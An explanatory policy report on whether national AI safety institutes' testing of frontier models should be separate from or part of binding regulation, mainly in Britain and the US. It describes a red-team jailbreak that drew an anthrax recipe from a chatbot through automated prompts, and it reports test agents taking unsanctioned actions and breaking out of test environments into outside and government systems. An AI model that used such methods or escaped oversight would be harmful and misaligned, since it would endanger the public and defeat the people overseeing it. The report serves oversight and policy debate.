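# Should a national AI safety institute's testing be part of AI regulation or separate from it?

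## What national AI testing institutes do and what a law could change

A national AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions with some version of one by October 2024. The names differ between countries and several have changed, so "testing institute" or "the institute" refers to any of them below. They mainly evaluate frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

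Most testing institutes have no legal power over the companies whose models they test. Developers provide their models by agreement and can still release them after a worrying result. As governments write binding laws for AI companies, they have to decide whether the institutes' testing should be part of regulation or separate from it.

### How an institute tests a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has published a detailed account of its procedure, most of it in 2024. AISI lacked the capacity to evaluate every release, so it first selected models by likely risk, which it estimated from the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

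The developer then has to agree. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) describes agreements in which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI accepted evaluation of their models before public release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. Companies do not have to sign, and those that do need not submit every model. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

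Testers would learn little from the ordinary product. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often place filters around them, so someone who uses the public version mostly learns how well the refusals hold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists what testers need to find out what a model can do without these safeguards. They need a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and a way to switch off the other safeguards. They also need to be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), talk regularly with the engineers who know it best, and compare their results with the company's own. Finally, they want a guarantee that the developer will not log their questions, since a developer who could read the test could prepare a model for it.

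Companies have supplied much of this voluntarily. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, test models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models. American developers also often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

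Release dates are usually close, so AISI's staff prepare and review their tests, scoring rules, comparison figures and a draft of the report before the model arrives. They leave only fine adjustments to prompts and tools until they have the model.

The tests run in tiers of increasing effort. In the light tier, software gives the model large sets of questions and tasks, and much of the grading is automatic. This takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a relevant advance on the best earlier models, the testers move to a standard tier of one to two weeks, in which they test the model by hand, devise new attacks on its safeguards and read individual successes and failures. A large jump in ability leads to several weeks of work by specialists, which can include a human uplift study comparing how well people do a task with the model and with existing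 tools such as an internet search. AISI presented this scheme in 2024 as a pilot and an ideal. Its staff did not yet know how often the light tests miss something that would have shown up in the heavier tests, which are not run in those cases.

AISI is most concerned with abilities that could help someone do harm on a large scale, especially in chemistry, biology and hacking, and with the ability to act for long stretches without human direction. In a typical hacking test, the model uses software tools to try to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Safeguards need a different kind of test. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story from 2026, describes four AISI experts trying to extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused plain requests, but the experts then ran a program that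 sent thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

AISI first shares its findings privately with the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that simulates attacks, told the newspaper that companies try to fix the problems and report back. AISI does not guarantee that its findings are accurate and takes no responsibility for the decision to release a model.

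The public sees only some of the institutes' work. AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and it withholds results that touch on trade secrets or national security. It can still publish quickly, and it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. In the United States, officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

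### Measuring, advising, setting standards and deciding

Debate about the institutes often treats four jobs as one. They are separable, and different people can do them.

Measuring risk means finding out what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. A recent American example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the private company Scale AI built with CAISI. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The best models scored roughly 67 percent, and models answered most of the questions that they themselves had flagged as potentially dangerous. Someone still has to decide how high a score may go before a model needs stronger safeguards, and who should require them. Measurement need not be a government job. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that his company could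 build such tests in any field officials cared about, but that the policy decisions had to stay with government.

Testing becomes advising when someone interprets the results for a person who has to act and is free to ignore the advice. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advises developers on which weaknesses to fix. It also advises ministers, and wrote in November 2024 that its evaluations gave governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene.

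Setting standards means agreeing in advance how to test and what results should count as dangerous. The most important standards are capability thresholds, which define abilities that should trigger particular safeguards once a test detects them. AISI began work on these thresholds in 2024 and wanted developers and governments to use the same set. CAISI's duties include developing guidelines and best practices and helping industry draw up voluntary standards, which become binding only when a law or contract refers to them.

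Of the four, only deciding what a company may do requires legal force. That decision can be made largely apart from the other three, as the American government showed in 2026 when the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that the evaluations had little influence on what happened. Officials and presidential advisers elsewhere in the administration made the decision.

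In 2024, AISI's staff judged the science of evaluation too young for an independent test to certify with confidence that a model is safe, which gave them their own reason to keep testing separate from release decisions. A law that made release depend on passing the institute's tests would turn each result into that kind of certificate, whatever caveats the testers attached.

### Three things a law could grant

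"Putting the institute into law" can also mean several things. A legislature could give it a statutory footing, with an act that establishes it and sets its duties and funding. It could grant access power, a legal right to demand a model, documents or staff time from a developer. Or it could grant stop power, a legal right to delay, restrict, suspend or withdraw a model.

Suppose a developer is a month from releasing a model, and the law has given a testing institute either a statutory footing, the power to access models, or the power to stop a release, but only one of the three. With only a statutory footing, the institute's existence is secure, but if the developer refuses to hand over the model, the testers must wait for the public release. With only access power, the testers can obtain the model, find that it helps novices break into computer networks and tell the developer, who can still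 release it on schedule. A minister could also close the institute, because it has no statutory footing. With only stop power, officials can block the release but must judge the model by whatever the developer chooses to show them.

Washington already has something close to two of these cases. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House science committee approved in June 2026, would write CAISI into law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* put the bill's funding at $20 million a year. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but companies could still refuse its requests. The export controls on Mythos and Fable were a stop power held by a department whose own testers needed the developer's consent for access.

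A legal power to demand access needs especially careful drafting. If the law granted a right only to "the model", a company could comply by providing the public version, which is the least useful to testers. The wording would have to cover each item on AISI's list, such as the helpful-only version, fine-tuning access and the time of the company's engineers.

### How the institutes began

Neither of the two leading institutes was created by legislation. AISI grew out of a frontier AI taskforce that the British government started in April 2023, and the government launched it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments and researchers.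 They also said that it "is not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation.

The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute and on 14 February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on security. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the science department that had housed it. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Neither the renaming nor the move needed an act of Parliament, because no act had created the institute.

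The American institute has a similar history, but its changes have been sharper. The Biden administration founded it within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025, secured agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed testing before release (CNA, *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that more than the name had changed. The old institute had promised to work with academics and civil society, while the new centre was to be industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

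By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. This report keeps the older name, CAISI, because the body did nearly all of its work under that name.

Other governments set up institutes of their own. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the Centre for Future Generations, reported that the European Commission's AI Office was the only one with regulatory powers. The table gives the position of six bodies, using 2024 figures for Canada and the AI Office.

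| Body | Host | Legal basis | Powers over companies | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office | Government decision | None | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, Commerce Department | Government decision; bill before Congress | None | About $15 million in 2026; under a third of AISI's staff |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Commission decision and EU AI Act | Enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models | €46.5 million to set up |
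| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | None | – |
| South Korea's institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the act | – |
| Canada's institute | Federal industry ministry | Government decision | None | C$50 million over five years |

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's figure of $15 million also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, because the loan is spread over two years. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

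The British figure comes from the AI Security Institute itself and may soon be out of date, because The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest a further £120 million. Funding matters a good deal, whatever the law provides. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in private companies. An institute with a legal right to demand every frontier model would still need enough of those experts to test the models.

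### Four positions

Defenders of the present arrangement want the institute to remain voluntary and advisory because they think companies share more with a partner than with an inspector. Others would establish it in law as an expert adviser, in some versions with the power to require access, and leave enforcement to a separate regulator. A third group would put testing inside the regulator, arguing that the people who find a danger should work for the body that can act on it. A fourth would have licensed private organisations do the testing, with government setting the licence terms and supervising the testers.

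## The case for keeping testing voluntary and advisory

The British government is the most prominent defender of voluntary testing. It argues that AISI already tests the leading models before release, that it gained this access without a law, and that anyone who wants a different arrangement should first show it would work better. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister since September 2025, made this argument most fully on 8 July 2026, in a hearing for the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

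### Access without a legal right

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Narayan whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over their models. Narayan replied that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained unreleased models by passing a law. He said Britain was the only country apart from the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He put this down to "capability, not statute", meaning the expertise the government had built up by working with the companies. He did not rule out a statute later, but asked why Britain should give up a method that worked.

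A stronger version of the argument, which Narayan did not spell out, is that useful testing depends on things a company would normally keep to itself, such as a model without its safeguards. If the testers could fine the company or block its product, it would have good reason to share only what the law required. Testers who can only advise are less of a threat, and they give the company free expert scrutiny. OpenAI's cooperation with AISI in 2025 went well beyond what a bare legal duty would have produced.

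Narayan's own facts support this only in part. The Japanese and Canadian institutes have no powers over companies either, yet on his account neither has Britain's access, so being harmless cannot be enough to win a company's trust. AISI's expertise seems to matter more, and AISI would keep its staff and budget if Parliament gave it a legal right to demand models. Britain's weak bargaining position is a better reason for caution. Narayan called the country's access "very tenuous" and accepted that the lack of home-grown AI companies limited what the government could do. (He counted Google DeepMind among the foreign companies, although he had told another committee in February that many of the teams behind its Gemini models work in London.)

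Voluntary testing can also change faster than a law. Narayan has said that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where AI is heading. When the UK government announced AISI's first AI trends report, it said the length of some hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. Any fixed set of tasks written into regulations would soon be too easy to show differences between models.

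An advisory institute can decide afresh for each model what its tests should cover, which is useful because the systems that need testing have changed. In 122 test runs in late July 2026, AISI recorded 19 actions that its testers had not sanctioned, 17 by agents (models that can act through software tools) running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these agents reached real people and systems outside the test. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) pointed out that a legal requirement would have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. Parliament could get much the same flexibility by giving the institute a legal right of access and letting it choose the tests, so the need for flexibility is a better argument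 against writing tests into law than against granting that right.

### Understanding before release, enforcement afterwards

Narayan does not want AI companies to go unregulated. At a February 2026 hearing for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he described a division of labour between AISI and existing regulators. Before release, AISI works out what a model can do and helps the developer reduce the risks. It also passes what it learns to other parts of government, including the communications regulator Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre. After release, existing regulators enforce existing law against anyone who breaks it, with or without AI.

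British ministers use the phrase "regulation at the point of use" for applying existing law to the ways people use AI. If an employer uses a chatbot to sort job applications and it discriminates against women, the employer is liable under equality law. If a company feeds customers' records into a model unlawfully, the Information Commissioner can act as it would with any other software. Narayan thinks governments regulate better when they start from a particular harm, and he compared AI to the internet and statistical methods, which have no regulator of their own. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, preferred the comparison with medicines, which need approval before anyone can sell them.

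His model allows new laws where a specific gap appears. When the government found that the Online Safety Act did not cover some AI chatbots, it sought powers to include them. It also decided that developers should face a distinct criminal liability over models that can create child sexual abuse material, which puts a legal duty on those who build models rather than on those who use them.

The weakness of this division is that there may be no regulator able to block a dangerous AI system before it is deployed. When Chakrabarti asked which regulators could do so, Narayan's only example was the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Three regulators had already told the committee that they could not approve or refuse a new AI product. Dame Chi Onwurah, attending from the Commons science committee, asked whether the government had finished the review of regulatory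 gaps that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a single review of that kind. His department had looked for gaps in online safety, but he could not speak for regulators outside its remit.

Regulation at the point of use works best when a regulator already supervises the user. It does much less to stop someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital's computers. Police and intelligence agencies deal with such people, but enforcement after the event may come too late. AISI concentrates on these dangers. Preventing them depends almost entirely on what happens before a model is released, when no British official has legal power to act.

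### What Britain promised and what it dropped

The present position is a retreat from what the government first proposed. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By November 2024 the government had also promised legislation for the institute. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that the institute wanted to work with more companies and that the promised law would make this easier. Less than two years later, Narayan treated a change to statute as a possible risk to access.

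The government's commitments were most specific in January 2025, when it replied to a report on AI by the Commons science committee. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. They also said they would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

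These were separate promises. The one about the institute would have made AISI's existence more secure. Its stated aim was to support voluntary testing, with no mention of a power to demand models or stop releases. Any compulsion would have come from the rules for companies.

The language changed within weeks. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the institute's new name in a statement in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He stressed its partnerships with companies and did not mention legislation. In July an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), a minister in the same department, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee "most AI systems" at the point of use. Clark did not answer the question, and "most" left out the few very powerful models that the manifesto had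 been about.

Ministers seem never to have announced that they were dropping the bill. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* still described it as forthcoming after Narayan's appointment that autumn. In February 2026 Narayan told the human rights committee that he saw no reason to reform AISI's design, though he would keep it under review. In July he said that a statutory basis "might be a helpful improvement" at some point. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a legal commentary from September 2026, found no progress on the bill under the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The consultation has not appeared either.

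Narayan sounded tougher in a speech on 12 October, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

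The comparison is awkward for defenders of voluntary testing because the 1833 act gave inspectors the right to enter mills and penalise owners who broke the rules, and AISI has neither power. The speech did not propose giving it either. Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that the government would look at reporting of serious AI incidents through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

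Burnham followed on 30 November with a much graver warning, telling senior MPs that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI could become too capable for people to control, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants an international agreement that would let independent experts check that developers are managing the risks. At home, he "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. He did not announce a law on testing, so the government has funded the capability that Narayan credits for Britain's access while leaving the legal position unchanged.

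### The American agreements and Japan's institute

American testing also relies on agreements. In August 2024 the body that became CAISI signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to receive major new models before and after release. It planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI accepted similar arrangements in May 2026.

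These agreements require little of companies. A signatory can still withhold a model from testing, and no statute penalizes a company that stops cooperating.

The Trump administration announced a wider testing effort in June 2026, directing several federal agencies to work with leading developers on cybersecurity and national security evaluations before models reached the public, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Testing remained voluntary for the companies. The administration argued that the evaluations could find weaknesses before powerful models spread.

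Later that month Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, proposed a bill that would require developers to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human control or a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This requirement could coexist with voluntary testing, because it covers incidents that have already happened and does not require a company to give officials access to an unreleased model.

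CAISI, the American institute, may not fit Narayan's theory that capability wins access. It is much smaller than AISI, and its director, Chris Fall, resigned in the summer of 2026 after three months in the job, according to the telecoms trade publication Capacity. CAISI has still tested unreleased models from the leading developers. These developers are all American companies or owned by one, and they have many reasons to stay on good terms with a government that can restrict their exports. Their cooperation is legally voluntary, but it may be due more to the government's power than to anything CAISI offers.

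Japan has an advisory institute and a law that mainly promotes AI. The institute publishes guidance on evaluating AI systems and on attacking them to find weaknesses. The AI Promotion Act, which the Japanese parliament passed in May 2025, sets up a national AI policy and asks businesses to cooperate with that policy. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance, but the act sets no fines for developers and does not require testing before release.

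### Developers as judges of their own models

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the company decides which models to submit, when to submit them and what to do about the results. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had questioned Narayan in July under an earlier name, made this objection in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it lists in British policy include the lack of a legal right to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt them. The committee nevertheless credited voluntary cooperation with making AISI's work possible and wanted the government to protect that cooperation.

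In July, Maynard had raised the more immediate problem that a company's timetable can limit even the tests it agrees to. He said that AISI could not verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a compressed testing window had left it with only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI had not evaluated the models and offered to send the committee more detail, but he did not say that AISI could have insisted on more time.

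His broader reply was that Britain cannot realistically aim to stop releases. "We cannot stop those models," he told Maynard, adding that Britain could not stop the powerful models coming out of China either. Many of those are open, so anyone can download and run them. He would rather use AISI's early knowledge to prepare the country's essential services for attack. This is a serious argument against relying on a British power to stop releases. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to provide models for testing or to report incidents, because the institute needs that information to help anyone prepare.

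The government has also appealed to the companies' own judgement. In October Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Anthropic offered an example of such restraint on the day of Burnham's warning, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety. Anthropic decided on the delay and its length itself, and AISI has no right to check whether six weeks is enough.

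Narayan has acknowledged how much the arrangement depends on others. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. After testing resumed, he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He said his conversations with the US government and the companies made him confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

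## The case for a statutory institute beside a separate regulator

Defenders of voluntary testing worry that companies would share less with testers who could also punish them. One answer is to have the testing institute measure what models can do and advise on the results, while a separate regulator issues orders and penalties. Parliament may establish both bodies by law, but the institute could not fine a company or block a release.

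Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Today the developer could release it anyway. With two bodies, AISI would send its finding to both the developer and the regulator. The regulator would hear the developer's side, decide whether the model crossed a legal limit and, if it did, order the developer to delay the release until it had fixed the problem. AISI's staff would have no say in the order and could keep helping the developer's engineers with the fix.

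Supporters of this design disagree about how soon Britain needs the regulator and which of the two bodies should be able to demand access to a model.

### An institute that never becomes a regulator

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) is a paper on the AI bill that the Labour government was then drafting. Its six authors came from the Tony Blair Institute and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. They also consulted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and policy staff from Microsoft and Meta, among others, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

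They wanted Parliament to make AISI an arm's-length body, a public body with operational freedom from ministers. It would develop better ways to evaluate frontier models, promote common international standards and help outside assessors check developers' safety practices. It could test models when that served its research, but would not run every test the law required. Companies would remain responsible for showing that their systems were safe, and could hire private assessors to check them.

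The argument against making AISI a regulator is that it would lose the trust of the companies it works with. AISI's standing rests on its technical expertise, like that of the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The argument for writing its independence into law is that ministers promised independence to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body set up in 2018, but never delivered it. On this view, the lack of independence made the centre less effective. The preferred model is the National Data Guardian, an adviser on health data with legal independence and no enforcement powers.

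Existing regulators would handle enforcement, with clearer responsibilities. The proposal accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier models, but left open whether it needed one soon, because the future risks were so uncertain. Until somebody took on the job permanently, ministers could penalise companies on evidence from AISI, with safeguards against political interference.

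This interim arrangement undercuts the reason for keeping AISI out of enforcement. The proposal was for AISI to monitor whether companies complied with the law and to report on it publicly. A company that expected to be fined after an AISI report would have good reason to treat AISI's staff as investigators, even though a minister would impose the fine. The separation is clearer if AISI reports only what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and the regulator judges whether the company has broken the law.

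The case for waiting has also weakened. In September 2024 the authors thought that existing frontier models posed limited risks to the public. Less than two years later, agents in AISI's own tests reached real people and systems without permission. The authors expected a new regulator to take several years to set up, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger is likely to start too late.

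### The Commons committee's regulator

According to SCL, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator distinct from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service if the developer could not control its risks.

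The power over training and testing goes further than most proposals for pre-deployment testing, which focus on release. The committee wants safeguards to apply during development, and its report cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems.

Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applied its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether its models met it. Former employees described commercial pressure, along with contracts and financial arrangements that discouraged staff from raising concerns.

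The committee identified ten gaps in the British system. The table sets each one beside the change the committee wants.

| Gap | Change the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm | Ministers decide which risks society should accept |
| No legal power to obtain models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check on safety claims | Developers must substantiate their claims, and the regulator can require outside verification |
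| Weak controls on training, testing and use inside the company | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No safety evidence required before release | Developers of high-risk systems must complete a safety assessment, with independent scrutiny, before deployment |
| No duty to report incidents | Developers must report incidents and near misses |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services |
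| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger protection where people can copy a model and keep it |
| Unclear liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and remedies for people harmed |
| Poor protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

Developers would also need a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. Otherwise, a company could pass with one version and sell a different one.

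The committee assigns each part of the work to a different body. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide which risks are acceptable. AISI supplies the technical evidence for those decisions, and the regulator enforces the requirements that follow. Ministers are involved because no experiment can settle how much risk is too much. If a test found that a model raised the share of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory procedure from 5 to 20 percent, a minister would have to judge whether the model's help with medical research justified the added risk, and defend that judgement in Parliament.

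This division protects AISI's scientists from being accused of making policy. It also means the regulator doesn't have to invent a limit while a company waits to launch a product. But it depends on ministers setting limits precise enough to enforce, and the first gap on the committee's list is that no such limits exist. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* instead proposes a single AI regulator that would both set policy and enforce it.

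Besides a regulator, the MPs want a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention on AI safety.

### Which body goes into law

The Tony Blair Institute's joint paper proposes legislating for AISI first and accepts a wait for the regulator, while the committee would legislate for the regulator first. In its summary, the committee asks the government to protect and strengthen AISI's cooperation with companies and its access to talented staff, but not to establish AISI by statute. SCL likewise reports a call for a statutory regulator but none for a statutory institute.

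A regulator created by an act of Parliament would rely on evidence from a body that ministers can reorganise without Parliament, as they did in July 2026. A later government that disliked the regulator's decisions could weaken the regulator without repealing anything, by cutting AISI's budget or giving its staff other work. Parliament could reduce this risk by putting AISI's duties and funding in the bill that creates the regulator.

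Parliament would also have to decide who can demand access to a model. The committee wants developers to give access to "independent evaluators", which could mean AISI, private testers or both. If AISI holds the right, it gains a power over companies that the joint paper did not propose, and it looks less like a partner. If the regulator holds the right and asks AISI to carry out the test, AISI formally remains an adviser, though the company still cannot refuse. Giving the right to the regulator seems better for AISI's relations with companies, because AISI could keep testing by agreement in ordinary cases and the regulator would step in only when a company refused.

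### What ministers have said so far

The government normally replies to a select committee's report within two months, so its formal response is due in January 2027. Ministers have already given some idea of what it will contain.

In September, two months before the report, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham went further on 30 November, suggesting that independent experts could work inside AI companies to check how they manage risks. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne told the Prime Minister that his principles echoed the committee's report, but asked whether companies would accept them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied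 that he had been talking directly to the companies and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene.

Byrne's example shows what a regulator could add to independent verification. An evaluator working under an agreement with a company may have to accept the company's redactions, but a regulator with a legal right to information could read the full version, even if the public could not.

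Burnham also gave AISI one of the jobs that the Tony Blair Institute had wanted for it, and this needed no new statute. 10 Downing Street announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The clearest objection to the committee's plan came on 6 December from the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reported that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had suggested the day before that developers must allow independent testing. Asked on the BBC whether the law could force them to, Reynolds said Britain might lose access to frontier models as a result. He thought having rules but "no one to regulate" was as bad as having an industry with no rules.

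Reynolds objected to legal duties on companies, whichever body enforced them, so separating the regulator from AISI does not resolve his objection. But the objection does not apply to a statute for AISI, which would give companies nothing new to comply with. A minister who shared his fear could accept the joint paper's first step and still reject the committee's proposed regulator.

### Other proposals for a regulator

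Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute have wanted legal powers over AI developers since 2024, but they have changed their minds about who should hold them. *Safety first?* (2024) reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had requested. Even when companies cooperated, testers could usually only send prompts to the model and could not examine its training data. The paper called for AISI and the sector regulators to be able to demand models, training data and documents. It also called for both to be able to block unsafe releases, which would have made AISI a regulator itself.

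The researchers compared voluntary testing to a system in which drug companies set the standards for their own trials and officials could not refuse approval. They expected a better system for AI to cost more than established safety regulators, which typically cost more than £100 million a year, because of the computing power and skills involved. A regulator on that scale would cost more each year than AISI does now, and companies might have to pay a levy.

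In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for any AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Three of them concerned who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know whether a system is safe, and what powers regulators would have to intervene. The Commons committee's division of labour answers all three, because ministers decide what "safe" means, AISI and other evaluators find out whether a system is safe, and the regulator intervenes.

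MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when harms came to light. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's technical ability but thought AISI's work was disconnected from regulatory action. This position is close to the Commons committee's and gives AISI a more cautious role than the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2024.

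In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. Under a principles-based system, the law sets broad duties, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe very low, and each company explains how it meets them. A rules-based system might instead prescribe particular tests. The researchers described AISI as a body set up to monitor risks. They thought Britain still had a gap because it regulated how people use AI but not how companies develop the most powerful models.

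Regulators depend more on technical advice when they enforce broad principles than when they enforce fixed rules. Under a principle, officials have to judge whether a company's whole argument for safety is convincing, rather than check whether it ran a required test, so they need people who understand the model well enough to find flaws in that argument.

Australia's government has chosen a design similar to the Commons committee's. On 10 November 2026 it announced that a new AI safety regulator would enforce standards for frontier companies, which would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. An Australian parliamentary committee then recommended more money for the existing AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wanted evaluators to have the same access to a laboratory's systems as its employees have.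 It suggested that companies training their models abroad could satisfy the requirements through the international network of safety institutes.

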